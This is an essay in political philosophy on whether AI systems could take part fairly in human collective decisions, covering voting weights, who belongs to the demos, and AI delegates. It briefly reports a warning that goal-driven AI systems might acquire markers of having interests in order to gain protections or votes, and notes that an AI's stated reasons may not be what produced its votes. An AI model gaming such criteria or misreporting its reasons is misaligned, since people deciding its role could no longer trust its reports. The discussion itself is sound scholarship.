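# AI systems as participants in human collective decisions: what fairness between humans and AI would mean

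## What a fair say means when one participant is an AI

A collective decision is a choice that several people make as a group and that binds all of them, such as a jury's verdict, a parliament's law or the result of a referendum. Political philosophers disagree about what each member can fairly claim in such a decision. The best-known answer is an equal vote. Most philosophers also include some claim about deliberation, the exchange of reasons before the group decides, because a member whom the others refuse to hear has a complaint even if her vote counts equally. The debate developed with human members in mind, who talk at roughly the same speed and can each hold only one seat.

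AI systems have begun to join human groups that make decisions together. Konstantin Scheuermann and Angela Aristidou report in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the software company Salesforce had a system called Einstein take part in its weekly meetings as early as 2018, and that the Polish rum producer Dictador and the Finnish IT firm Tieto gave AI systems leadership positions. Some of that was probably publicity, but whether a powerful AI system could take part fairly in a group decision with humans is now a practical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what "fairly" means.

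### From admission to the count

Suppose a panel of four residents and one AI system has 60 minutes to divide the $1 million left in a town's budget after fixed costs. The options are a flood wall for the streets by the river, road repairs, and longer library hours. One of the residents lives by the river. At the end of the hour the panel votes, and the town council carries out the result.

The hour covers only part of the decision. Before it begins, somebody has chosen the five members and set the agenda. The panel can't choose a tax cut, even if it would prefer one, because that isn't on the agenda. Then the members speak. Being heard is a separate stage from speaking, since a resident can use all her time without anyone taking up her point. The count comes last, under a rule that sets whose votes count and how many are needed to win.

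Members can hold different rights at these stages. A seat is membership of the group, with access to its meetings and papers. Voice is the right to address the group before it decides, a vote is a counted share in the decision, and a veto is the power to block a result that the others have voted for. People often hold some of these rights without the others. A town's lawyer, for example, may have a seat and a voice but no vote, while a shareholder who votes by mail has no voice. A member with a veto can't use it to build the flood wall, but can block everything else until the others agree to the wall.

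Scheuermann and Aristidou apply a simpler version of this to AI. They combine voice rights and decision rights to get four roles. A "facilitator" has neither right, a "consultant" has only a voice, an "optimizer" decides without arguing, and a "collaborator" argues and votes like a human member. The scheme is useful, but it makes the facilitator look more harmless than it is. One of their examples is a system that compiles an agenda, reserves time for the concerns of absent parties and keeps speakers to their limits. Whoever does that for the budget panel can greatly affect the outcome without voicing an opinion or casting a vote.

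It also matters whose statements the system produces. An AI participant contributes its own statements to the group, and perhaps a vote. An AI mediator summarises, moderates or drafts for the group without arguing for an outcome. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses a system that takes each member's written opinion, drafts a statement of common ground and redrafts it after the members criticise it. An AI delegate speaks or votes on behalf of a particular person or group. The Stanford Social Innovation Review article gives the example of a system on a wildlife conservation board that represents the animals' interests, proposes measures and votes on them. If a resident only asks a chatbot to check a figure and then makes the point herself, the chatbot is her tool and the panel has no AI member.

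"Powerful" here refers to four abilities. The first is speed. Tessler and colleagues report that their mediator drafts a group statement in seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. The second is breadth of knowledge, or at least of reading. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long written responses to a land-use dispute, which Weinberg thinks a municipal government could not have done before. The third is persuasive skill, which experimenters measure by how far listeners change their minds. The fourth is the ability to run as many copies at once, so a town that can afford one AI member can probably afford fifty.

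### Four accounts of a fair say

Most people would probably define a fair say as equal procedure, meaning that the rules treat all members alike. The political scientist James Fishkin, whose work Tessler and colleagues summarise, defines political equality in much the same way, as everyone's voice or vote counting equally. He names two other goals, inclusion (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (they think the issue through), and argues that the three conflict. A mass vote is equal and inclusive but involves little thinking together, while a small structured assembly is equal and thoughtful but leaves most people out. In the budget panel, equal procedure would give every member, including the AI, 12 minutes and one vote.

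Anyone with a stopwatch can check whether the panel has kept to such a rule, which is a real advantage, but the rule doesn't account for what a member can do with 12 minutes. Weinberg states a more demanding deliberative ideal, in which participants must be able to speak and to be heard on roughly equal terms. It's much less clear how a chair could distribute attention than speaking time.

The rest of this debate relies on a distinction that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin makes in *Equality, Democracy, and Constitution*, a 1989 lecture that draws on his earlier essay "Political Equality". A person's *impact* is the difference she can make on her own, by voting or choosing one way rather than another. Her *influence* also includes the difference she makes by leading others to believe or vote as she does. If five panel members each have one vote, they have equal impact, even if the chair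 forbids one of them to speak. Since nearly everyone thinks such censorship wrongs the silenced member, political equality can't consist only in equal impact.

Dworkin does not think influence should be equal. A standard complaint is that a Rockefeller's money buys him far more influence than other citizens have. Dworkin points out that this could be wrong either because any large inequality of influence is a defect, or because this one comes from an unjust distribution of wealth. To tell these explanations apart, he imagines a society that has distributed wealth justly, where some people still have more influence because they have studied harder or because they have lived so admirably that others trust them. If inequality of influence were itself the problem, this society would have to limit these people's influence. Dworkin sees nothing there to correct, and he calls political campaigning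 under a self-imposed cap on influence a "pointless minuet of deference".

According to Daniel Wodak's *Political Equality of What?* (2023), the dominant view among philosophers is that political equality requires equal *opportunity* for influence, rather than equal influence. On this view, an AI member may sway the panel more than any resident does, as long as each resident had as good a chance to do so.

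When one resident has more influence because she has read the town's accounts, her advantage seems unobjectionable largely because the others could have read them too. That reason doesn't extend to an AI system that can read forty years of accounts while someone finishes a sentence, since no resident could have learned to do that. Dworkin's case against limits on influence also applies poorly to AI. He objects that people who hold themselves back can't treat politics as part of their moral lives, in which, as he sees it, only the truth of their convictions should count. He also wants citizens to take pride or shame in what their community does, as the players in an orchestra do in a performance. If an AI system has no moral life and takes no share in the town's success or failure, capping its influence deprives it of neither, though the residents may miss something useful. It seems one could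 accept everything Dworkin writes about citizens and still cap the AI's influence.

In *Democracy and Proportionality*, the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose that power in any decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. By stakes they mean how much the options affect how well a person's life goes, so feeling strongly about an issue isn't enough. On their account, "one person, one vote" is right for national elections because citizens' stakes there are roughly equal, but it goes wrong where stakes differ a lot. They think proportionality explains why towns decide local matters without asking the whole country, and why nobody else gets to decide where a person must live.

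Their principle has a mathematical form. Write I(x) for how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that counts a gain for more the worse off the person is who receives it. In a vote between x and y, each person's vote gets the weight

|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|,

which is the size of the difference that the choice makes to her. Suppose everyone votes according to her interests. Then the total weight behind x exceeds the total weight behind y exactly when the sum of f(I) over all members is higher under x. The weighted majority therefore always picks the option with the higher total. It also can't go round in circles, as ordinary majorities can when one majority prefers A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, because the options now sit on a single numerical scale.

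Suppose that, in the budget panel, the flood wall is worth 10 more than road repairs to the resident by the river, and road repairs are worth 3 more than the wall to each of the other three. (These numbers are invented and already include f.) With one vote each, the roads win 3–1. With weighted votes, the wall wins 10 to 9. If the AI then votes for the roads with a weight of only 2, the roads win 11 to 10, and a member with no stake in the result has overruled the person with the most to lose. Proportionality therefore gives no vote to an AI member with no interests of its own, and would give one that had interests a vote in proportion to them.

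An obvious objection is that if the town could measure stakes this exactly, it would already know the best decision and could skip the vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that stakes show the size of a person's interest but not its direction. Everyone on the panel can see that the wall matters enormously to the resident by the river without knowing whether she wants it. The reply seems right for rough measurements, which are all they claim to need, since they offer the principle as a guideline and don't insist on exact proportions. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby argue that this way of weighting votes is open to serious objections, and they defend another proportional criterion that they think fits better with the value of personal autonomy. This disagreement is about how to turn stakes into weights, so resolving it wouldn't obviously help an AI that has no stakes.

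Brighouse and Fleurbaey's argument about experts implies that an AI that knows more than everyone else should not get extra votes, because knowledge confers no right to represent other people's interests. They allow an exception where all voters want the same thing and differ only in how well informed they are, which is rarely true of budgets. They accept that experts may have more influence in the discussion, as long as listeners have thought about publicly stated reasons and accepted them, so that the resulting votes are really the listeners' own. This test allows influence that comes from skill at giving reasons, but rules out influence that comes from charisma, manipulation, threats, bribes or what they call associational strength, the extra leverage of belonging to a group above a certain size.

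The test sorts an AI's abilities fairly well. Broad knowledge that reaches the residents as checkable arguments is legitimate influence. Fifty copies that all press for road repairs look like associational strength. Persuasive skill could be legitimate or not, depending on whether the residents respond to the reasons or to how the system presents them, and I(x) doesn't help determine which. Brighouse and Fleurbaey admit that they have no method for putting the test into practice. They mention a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Christiano to give equal voice to the *options*, which would reduce the advantage of large groups. In the budget panel, each project would get 20 minutes, regardless of how many members or copies wanted to speak for it.

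In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues that accounts of democracy in terms of freedom or fair shares are incomplete because people also have claims against inferiority, meaning claims that nobody stand above or below them. If one member of a panel always got her way and always chose well, the others might end up with excellent roads and a fair share of the money, but they would still be her subordinates. This implies that an AI member may advise and persuade the residents but must not hold a position in which they have to obey it.

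If the AI is not a someone, the residents can't strictly be inferior to it, any more than a driver is inferior to a traffic light. But they might well be inferior to the company that trained it or the official who wrote its instructions, and that seems the more worrying hierarchy in practice. In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Daniel Sharp (2024) asks whether Kolodny has adequately explained why social hierarchies are objectionable in themselves. This question matters more here than it does among humans, because without such an explanation it's hard to tell whether obeying a machine would be the same wrong as obeying a master or would only resemble it.

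### Fairness to the residents and fairness to the AI

So far "fair" has mostly meant fair to the four residents. Adding the AI as an equal member reduces each resident's share of the votes from a quarter to a fifth and their speaking time from 15 minutes to 12. Those losses are modest and easy to calculate. The resident arguing for the wall could lose much more influence than that, depending on how far the others now follow the AI when they would have followed her, and speaking time doesn't measure this. She could also gain influence if the AI's figures support her case.

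Fairness to the AI is a separate question, which arises only if an AI can be wronged. Suppose the chair switches it off after five minutes. The residents may have lost some good advice, but the system has no complaint unless it has interests. If it has interests and the budget affects them, it may have a complaint of its own. Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't discuss AI, but they do discuss children, future generations and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who have interests at stake but can't fully look after them in a meeting, or can't attend one. They would give trustees the share of power that these people can't exercise themselves. Present AI systems may be in the reverse position, since they can clearly argue well in a discussion but it's uncertain whether they have any interests to protect. Fluent argument is therefore poor evidence that a speaker has a claim to be in the meeting,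 and the tests for who belongs to the deciding group have to be based on something else.

An AI delegate complicates this, because the people it represents can be wronged even if the system can't. Scheuermann and Aristidou want AI to speak for future generations and the natural environment because they can't speak for themselves. If the budget panel's AI represented residents not yet born, who will need the flood wall more than anyone now living, switching it off would be unfair to them.

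The two kinds of fairness can also call for opposite rules. Cutting the AI's time to two minutes might restore the residents' influence. It might also be unjust to the AI, but only if the AI has interests. Giving the AI its full 12 minutes would meet any claim it has to equal treatment, but it would not help residents who had lost influence to it.

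## Who is entitled to take part

A town can invite an AI system onto its budget panel because the system's advice is useful, just as it might invite a lawyer. The town doesn't wrong the lawyer if it decides to do without her. But a resident by the river has standing, meaning a claim in her own right to take part in the decision, and a panel that met without her would owe her an explanation.

Democratic theorists discuss standing as a question about the *demos*, the group of people who should govern or elect those who govern. In practice states mostly go by citizenship, but that can't fully answer the question, because somebody had to decide who counts as a citizen, and the people they left out can ask why. There are now two competing principles for whom to include. The all-affected principle includes everyone whose interests a decision affects, while the all-subjected principle includes everyone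 whom the decision binds. If a town's budget pays for a wall that pushes water downstream and floods a farmer's fields just outside the town limits, the farmer is affected by the budget but not bound by the town's rules. A tourist has to follow the town's parking rules but is barely affected by next year's budget.

Neither principle explicitly requires participants to be human. Some democratic associations have municipalities, states or companies as members, so many people's first reaction, that voting is simply for humans, is hard to turn into an argument. Anyone who wants to exclude AI systems has to point to a difference that matters for membership.

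### Everyone whom the decision affects

The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the all-affected principle entitles everyone, everywhere, to take part in every decision. He reasoned that whom a decision affects depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who is in the group, so the only safe course is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. Other versions of the principle are narrower, but they all require the decision to make a causal difference to at least one of a member's interests.

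Suppose the budget panel could save money by cancelling the contract for its own AI member. That would affect the system, but it's less clear that the system has an interest in staying. The philosopher John Basl describes a very thin kind of interest, which he calls a *teleo interest*. Anything organised towards a goal has a teleo interest in whatever helps it reach that goal. A tree has one in water, and a chess program has one in whatever helps it win. If teleo interests are enough for membership, existing AI systems already belong in the demos, but so do viruses, which would then be entitled to take part when a health committee plans a vaccination campaign.

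A defender of the principle can avoid this by saying that only some interests entitle a being to take part. A *political patient* is a being whose interests deserve political concern for its own sake. The term adapts "moral patient", the usual term in ethics for a being that others can wrong. A forest may deserve a town's concern because people care about it, without being a political patient. The same may be true of an AI system when the interests at stake are really those of its owner or users.

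One proposal is that autonomy makes something a political patient. Kim Angell, whose criticism of weighted voting came up earlier, counts only people's interest in leading an autonomous life. One convenient result is that children and tourists don't get a vote. The proposal would admit a future AI that could form, revise and pursue plans for its life, apparently even if the AI placed no value on its own autonomy. But the restriction excludes too much. If only autonomous beings have interests that count, then young children who lose their playground in a budget cut have no interest that the panel needs to consider, and most people who deny children the vote don't believe that.

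The main alternative view is that a being is a political patient if it is conscious, meaning that it can have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Children, people with severe intellectual disabilities and many animals then qualify, while trees and chess programs don't. Whether a more advanced AI qualifies depends on whether it is conscious, which political theory can't settle.

### Everyone whom the law binds

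The all-subjected principle may not avoid the problem, even though whether a law binds someone sounds like a plain fact. A popular version defines being subject to the law as being exposed to the state's coercion. But many legal philosophers think that law can exist without force behind it. Another difficulty is that coercion matters because of what it does to people, so a principle about the coerced tends to turn back into a principle about the affected.

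Goodin treats subjection as purely legal, so someone is subject to a law if it gives them legal duties. Only a legal person, an entity that the law recognises as a holder of rights or duties, can have such duties, but legal systems grant that status widely. Infants have it, although they can't bring a lawsuit themselves, and India and New Zealand have extended it to rivers. Saudi Arabia made a robot called Sophia a citizen. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider an "electronic personality" for sophisticated systems. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued that software could take control of a company, which is already a legal person, without becoming a legal person itself.

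If entitlement to take part depends on whom the law currently recognises, a legislature could bring AI systems into the demos by changing a definition in a statute. That makes legal recognition a poor test of entitlement, because the excluded wanted to know whom the law *ought* to give a say.

A more demanding reading starts from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that every legal system claims legitimate authority over the people it governs. Such a claim makes sense only when those it is addressed to could accept it. So a member of the demos must be a legal person who can comply with the law and recognise it as legitimate. A river cannot comply with the law, so this reading excludes it even if a court has declared it a legal person.

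Following rules is harder for a machine than it looks. A 2017 study of self-driving cars and Dutch traffic law found that the rules conflict and use vague terms, so a programmer can't simply write them all down in advance. Language models have since become much better at reading vague text, so this obstacle looks smaller now, but a system that understands a rule may still break it.

The last condition is the difficult one. People rarely commit murder and rarely jump off tall buildings, and these patterns look much alike to an outside observer, but the reasons behind them differ. People avoid jumping because of what would happen to them, whereas a citizen who obeys a law because it is the law treats its authority as a reason in itself. This requires the capacity to make a moral judgement about whether the government is entitled to obedience. An anarchist who has concluded that no state is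 legitimate still has this capacity, because it doesn't depend on agreeing that the government is entitled to obedience.

AI systems can already write a competent essay on whether a law is legitimate, but it is much less clear whether anything in them amounts to believing it. Some philosophers think that a machine that behaves like a moral agent in all relevant respects is one, while others think that such behavior is not enough. If the second group is right, getting better at argument would not qualify an AI for membership in the demos on this reading.

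### Interests and judgement

A connection to a decision doesn't by itself determine who is entitled to take part in it. The all-affected principle needs an account of patiency to exclude viruses, and the all-subjected principle needs an account of *political agency*, the capacity to judge political matters and act on that judgement. Applied separately, the amended principles would still admit some strange members. The all-affected principle, limited to conscious beings, would admit a machine that can suffer but can't follow a discussion about roads. Once the law had made it a person, the all-subjected principle would admit a machine that has excellent political judgement but to which nothing matters, including its own existence.

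The reasons behind the two principles suggest that a member needs both interests and the ability to judge and act. The usual argument for including everyone affected by a decision is that it gives them control over what happens to them, but a being that can't judge or act can't exercise control. The usual argument for including everyone subject to the law is that law threatens their freedom, but a being without interests has no interest in freedom. The table shows how far the tests diverge.

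| System | Has any interest affected | Is conscious and affected | Counts as a legal person | Can recognise legal authority | Has both patiency and agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | No | If the law says so | No | No |
| Machine that suffers but can't judge | Yes | Yes | If the law says so | No | No |
| Machine that judges but has no experiences | Yes | No | If the law says so | Yes | No |
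| Machine with a humanlike mind | Yes | Yes | If the law says so | Yes | Yes |

Requiring voters to be both political patients and political agents excludes children, but it doesn't imply that their interests don't count. A child is a political patient who can't yet act as a political agent, so she needs a trustee. A machine that could suffer but not judge would be in roughly her position. A machine that could judge but not suffer would be more like the town's lawyer, except that it would have no interests of its own. The panel might be foolish to ignore such a machine, but couldn't wrong it.

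A current language model can discuss almost any item on a town's agenda, so it doesn't belong in the chess program's row. But its fluency isn't enough to determine which of the other rows it belongs in.

### Emma's missing vote

*AI and Political Theory* (2026), a survey of the field, calls AI rights a "contested possibility". The case that exclusion could wrong an AI is easiest to see when the facts about its mind are as favourable as possible, as they are in an example from the philosophers Bradley and Saad's *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025).

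In their story, a company called OpenMind builds Emma in 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. She is a whole-brain emulation, a computer system that mirrors the causal structure of a brain. OpenMind then aligns her, shaping her goals to fit human values. It tests her in simulations, sometimes letting her believe she has escaped into the real world. When she makes an undesirable choice, it erases her memory, adjusts her and tests her again. One stage of this takes about ten million years of her subjective time and just under two years of everyone else's. Eventually OpenMind sells copies of her as workers.

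Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs in this treatment, the last of which is wrongful disenfranchisement. Emma lives under legal, political and economic rules, but she can't vote, own property or enter contracts of her own accord. OpenMind doesn't even let her develop political opinions, because it wants a product that annoys nobody. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Emma's mind is much like that of an ordinary human adult.
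2. Rational agents with minds like that have a significant interest in having a say over the social arrangements that affect them.
3. Emma has no say over hers.
4. So her exclusion plausibly wrongs her, unless someone can justify it.

OpenMind might appoint a welfare officer to defend Emma's interests inside the company. Bradley and Saad think this may well be necessary but is far from sufficient, because many of the rules that shape her life come from governments and markets that the company doesn't control.

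The first premise makes Emma both a moral patient, because a mind like ours has experiences and interests, and an agent, because such a mind can weigh political reasons. The story stipulates a science of consciousness advanced enough to support the claim about experience. Without it, Bradley and Saad suggest, it would be reasonable on present evidence to give at least a 50% probability to an emulation like Emma being conscious and having moral interests, and unreasonable to go below 1% for interests comparable to a human's. Even at 1%, they argue, her treatment would need a justification. They compare her to coma patients who are probably conscious. It would be wrong to do things that would hurt these patients if they were conscious, even if they turned out not to be.

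The comparison is persuasive about suffering but weaker about votes. Sparing a coma patient pain usually places little burden on other people. A vote, however, is a share of power over others, so giving one to a being that probably has no interests takes some power from people who certainly do. The town could discount the AI's vote by the probability that it has interests, giving it a hundredth of a vote at 1%. This would hardly affect the residents unless someone ran several hundred copies of the AI. Bradley and Saad's policy suggestions include a moratorium on more advanced systems, taxes on mistreatment, and legal protection for AI systems that merit moral concern, but not votes.

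Their second example, Antony, is closer to the systems that companies build. He descends from today's deep-learning models, begins running in 2030 and matches or exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. He also has a *global workspace*, a hub that collects information from different parts of the system and broadcasts it to the rest. According to one leading scientific theory, this is roughly what consciousness is. Bradley and Saad cite a 2020 survey in which about half of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that future AI systems could be conscious, while 22% rejected it or leaned against it. They add that Antony might have interests even without consciousness, if desires or agency are enough.

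All this may be reason to treat Antony decently. But premise 1 relied on Emma's resemblance to a human adult, and Antony's psychology is alien. Bradley and Saad point out that this makes it harder to be confident that he has interests, and harder to rule out harms to him that humans can't imagine. It also seems to weaken his claim to a vote, because nobody knows whether having a say is good for a mind like his.

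Bradley and Saad warn that if legal protections depend on markers of having interests, AI systems with goals of their own may acquire those markers to get the protections. The right to vote would be a stronger incentive than legal protections, both for such systems and for any company that expected its product to vote in the company's interest.

### Accountability, changing places and ready-made goals

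Even if an AI had interests and good judgement, someone might object that it doesn't live under the law as citizens do. An AI member of a panel voting on a flood wall has no home that could flood and pays no tax. A resident who votes against the wall may later have her home flooded. She also pays for the panel's mistakes through her taxes, and a court can fine or imprison her.

In *The Artificial Voter*, Lebrun asks under what conditions AI should have voting power. One of the possible objections listed there is a version of this worry. According to this objection, political legitimacy requires accountability, through the people's rights to take power back from those who exercise it (*revocation*) and to demand reasons from them (*justification*).

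These demands are reasonable for a mayor, but democracies don't usually make them of voters. Under a secret ballot, a citizen can vote for a terrible reason without telling anyone, and her neighbours can't take her vote away afterwards. If a lack of accountability disqualified AI voters, it would seem to disqualify most human ones. The objection is stronger for the budget panel, whose members decide on behalf of a whole town. An AI on the panel could formally meet the demands, since the council can end its contract and the system will give reasons for its votes. But those reasons may not be what produced the votes, and the threat of removal won't influence a system that doesn't mind being removed.

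If the AI does have standing, revocation causes a different problem, because a member whom the others can switch off after an unwelcome vote isn't an equal member. The objection also doesn't show that Emma has no claim. She lives under more rules than any citizen, and OpenMind enforces them inside her head. So accountability is a good reason to keep an AI without interests out of public office, but it doesn't justify excluding one that lives under the group's decisions.

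The next objection is that humans and AIs may be unable to imagine changing places with each other, which on a familiar view people must be able to do in order to deliberate together. *The Justification-Application Spectrum* (Megan Wu, 2021) explains that the philosopher Seyla Benhabib builds this requirement into her rules for moral dialogue, which require participants to ask what others would want if they were the affected party. A resident can, with effort, imagine being old or poor, but it's hard to see what she would imagine if she tried to picture being a system that runs as many copies at once and may experience nothing.

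The political theorist Iris Marion Young (1997), in *Asymmetrical Reciprocity*, rejects the requirement that participants be able to change places, even among humans. She argues that people's life histories and social positions differ too much for anyone to understand another person by imagining herself in that person's place. According to Wu, Young fears that people will substitute their own idea of what someone wants for what she actually wants, which is especially dangerous when the person doing the imagining has more power. Respect then has to allow for the differences between people, including the history of power between them. If Young is right, failing to change places with an AI is an extreme case of something that happens in every meeting between humans, and it can't by itself justify excluding the AI.

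Not everyone accepts Young's account. Wu defends Benhabib on the ground that people can imagine themselves in each other's place to stay open to each other, without claiming to know each other completely. La Caze (2008), in *Seeing Oneself through the Eyes of the Other*, finds problems in Young's use of wonder and the gift to describe asymmetrical respect, and argues that self-respect complicates her account. *Asymmetrical Reciprocity and Practical Agency* replies to both sides that recognising another person as a moral agent takes symmetry as well as asymmetry. If so, part of Young's objection still holds, since it isn't obvious what a resident and an AI have in common.

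Young's argument also assumes that the other party has a point of view to misunderstand. It supports Emma, whose point of view humans might get badly wrong. For instance, her employers have trained her to say that she loves filing taxes, so they might assume that she does. The argument does not support a system that has no point of view. So this objection, too, seems to depend more on facts about minds than on how well anyone can imagine them.

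The third objection, which at first seems the most damaging, is that an AI's vote looks like an extra vote for its maker, because the maker chose its goals. One reply, based on the philosopher Christian List's view, is that however an AI system came to exist, it is a new agent, distinct from its designers and owners, once it passes a certain threshold of autonomy. Elena Popa doubts that AI systems will ever be independent enough to count as moral agents. Human voters also get their first values from others, such as parents and schools, but a parent can't delete a belief from a daughter's mind. OpenMind can, and it does so when Emma begins to think it wrong for humans to dominate AI systems.

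Bradley and Saad call this brainwashing, which makes the objection awkward because OpenMind would be taking away Emma's convictions and then citing their absence as a reason to deny her a vote. But giving her the vote in that condition would give a say to OpenMind rather than to her.

Perhaps Emma's makers could ask for her agreement, or design her to be content from the start. Bradley and Saad discuss an example from Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, a conscious spacecraft called Sun Probe. Its makers give it a deep desire to plunge into the sun and collect data on the way, and it joyfully affirms the mission as its own. Bradley and Saad reply that Emma's makers can't simply build in her values but have to shape them through long training, and that consent produced by this training can't justify it. They also think a being like Emma should have the chance to reflect on her values and possibly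 change them.

That suggests that a system has a political will of its own if it can examine and revise its values without its maker reversing the result, whoever wrote its first goals. But OpenMind gives Emma an aversion to reflecting on her values because it considers such reflection dangerous. The budget panel would probably agree, since four residents have good reason to prefer an AI member whose values stay as its developers set them. The systems that are safe enough to admit may therefore have the weakest claim to take part, because they are the least able to revise their own values.

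### Does knowing more earn a larger say?

Someone might go further and argue that AI deserves more than an equal place, because it knows more. Lebrun mentions three ways AI might do better than human voters: it could process more information, avoid some cognitive biases, and represent interests that elections neglect, such as those of future generations.

John Stuart Mill made the classic version of this argument, about human voters, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He proposed *plural voting*, in which better educated citizens would have more than one vote. He thought nearly every adult should have a vote, because exclusion treats a person as if she didn't matter, but he saw no insult in admitting that some people's opinions deserve more weight than others'. He used occupation and education as rough evidence of competence, and wanted poor people to be able to earn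 extra votes by examination. He also held that the privileged voters must never be able to outvote everybody else.

On the budget panel, Mill's limit would allow the AI three votes, since the four residents could still defeat it together. But the AI would then need to persuade only one resident to win. With the road enthusiast's support, for example, it could beat the other three residents 4–3. If it had one vote, as each resident does, it would need to persuade two of them.

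David Estlund replies to Mill in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepts that political questions may have better and worse answers, and that some people may be better at finding them, but he denies that those people should therefore be in charge. A doctor usually knows better than her patient what he should eat, but that gives her no right to decide what he eats. Authority over others needs a justification acceptable from all reasonable points of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who is wise. Estlund adds that an educated group may share unidentified biases, which could cancel out the benefit of its education.

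Tests of forecasting ability seem to have improved since Mill's day. A town can compare an AI's flood forecasts with the actual floods, and all reasonable people might come to accept that it forecasts better than they do. But no record of past floods will settle how much the river resident's home matters compared with longer library hours. The worry about hidden bias also applies, since the residents can't easily check what an AI has picked up in training.

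Lebrun starts from the fact that people already accept superior AI decisions in aviation safety and medical diagnosis. But aviation falls under the exception that Brighouse and Fleurbaey make for experts, because passengers all want the plane to land safely. The exception doesn't cover a town budget, since residents want different things from it.

Estlund's reply is harder to accept when the AI knows far more than the residents. If it could reliably foresee a disaster that they would vote to ignore, insisting on their authority might lead to deaths, and Estlund himself defends democracy partly because it tends to make fairly good decisions. Even so, the residents could get most of the benefit of the AI's knowledge by listening to it, as the patient can by listening to his doctor. Giving the AI extra votes would make a difference only when the residents had heard its reasons and still disagreed,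 and that is when it most needs a justification other than knowledge for overruling them.

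## Whom an AI participant speaks for

When an AI member of a town's budget panel argues for road repairs, the residents can't judge the argument properly until they know whose view it is. The system may have formed the view by reading the town's accounts, a paving company may own the system, or a resident who couldn't come may have sent it to argue for her.

*The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, is the standard work on speaking for others. Literally, to represent someone is to make an absent person present. Pitkin examines theories that focus on how the representative got the job (authorisation) or on whether people can hold her to account afterwards, for instance by voting her out. She thinks both leave out what the representative does while she has the job. On Pitkin's account, representing people means acting in their interest while responding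 to their wishes. A representative uses her own judgement, unlike a messenger, but if she keeps going against people's wishes, she owes them a good explanation.

### Itself, its owner, a user or the absent

An AI that speaks for itself represents nobody, so it sits on the panel as an adviser unless it has its own claim to take part, which nobody can yet establish. This role is fair to the residents as long as they can disregard the AI's advice and end its contract. But it's hard to be sure that an AI speaks only for itself, because its developer chose how to train it.

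If the AI speaks for the company that owns it, it is accountable to that company, which has authorised it and can correct it quickly, but not to the residents. This is acceptable when the owner is entitled to run the meeting. Salesforce's Einstein, which according to the Stanford Social Innovation Review gave executives insights from customer data, spoke in the firm's own meetings. A paving company has no such right on a town panel. Its AI may argue for road repairs, as company lobbyists do before a council, provided everyone knows who sent it. Giving the AI a vote, however, would give the company a share in a decision that belongs to the town.

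A delegate for one user has the clearest authorisation. If the resident by the river works nights, she can choose a system, tell it what she wants, check what it said and replace it if she is unhappy. This is fair to her if the delegate reports her views accurately. It is fair to the others if the delegate takes her place, but not if she also attends, because she is then in effect represented twice, or if only she can afford a delegate.

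An AI can also speak for absent parties, such as future generations, animals and marginalised groups. Future generations and animals can't authorise it themselves, so somebody else has to, and they can't dismiss it if it misrepresents them. Pitkin also requires that the represented be capable of acting and judging for themselves, since otherwise the speaker is only taking care of them. By that standard, an AI could be a guardian for animals, but not their representative. Members of marginalised groups, however, are alive and have opinions. If a town lets an AI speak for them without asking them, it probably makes their exclusion worse.

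### How to build a delegate

Suppose the river resident does send a delegate. Its builder first has to find out what she thinks. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) used a short interview to do this. Its delegates represented members of the US public in discussions about how to divide a budget among four priorities in AI policy. On deepfakes, for example, the priorities were detection tools, public education, penalties and the right to have content removed. Each delegate asked the person it represented how they would divide the money, then asked two follow-up questions.

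A builder can also collect views before any particular decision comes up. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website on which each delegate interviews its user and keeps a written memory of her opinions, which it takes into every discussion. The user sets how often the delegate looks for new discussions, and it joins those where it judges that it knows her views well enough. She may be unaware of most of these discussions while they are happening.

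The simplest way to make a general language model speak for a particular person is to give it written instructions. The instructions that Anthis and colleagues used require the model to attribute views to the person it represents, and forbid it to invent positions for her or to accept or reject a proposal on her behalf. It may only say what she would probably think of one. These limits protect her less than they appear to, because a separate AI system writes the group's budget and finishes it whether or not anyone has accepted it. The model can therefore express her likely views but cannot veto the budget for her.

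The alternative is to train the model on examples. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, used records from 2,290 people in the UK who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. The groups had used the kind of AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues discuss, so each person had written an opinion and then a criticism of the mediator's draft. Jarrett and colleagues trained models to write the criticism, given the question, the person's opinion and the draft. Training raised the probability that the models assigned to the criticisms people had actually written. The researchers kept 462 of the people out of the training data to test the models on new people.

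One participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained model wrote much the same thing. The smaller trained model only agreed with the draft, and the larger model without the extra training questioned whether the tax was needed.

A delegate can produce a speech, a criticism or something close to a vote. On Habermolt, each delegate writes a short opinion, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks all the proposed statements. The website then picks a winner by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares each pair of statements by how many delegates prefer one to the other.

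### How to check its accuracy

The most direct check is to predict something the person has already said. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had an AI system interview 90 people about the minimum wage and hiring domestic or foreign workers. A language model then used the transcripts to predict each person's support for a policy. On average, the predictions matched 82% of the positions people had stated in an earlier survey. Agora is a tool for teaching students to draft compromises, so nobody's vote depended on the predictions. But if five AI delegates voted with that accuracy and made their errors independently, the chance of all five voting as their users wished would be 0.82⁵, or about 37%.

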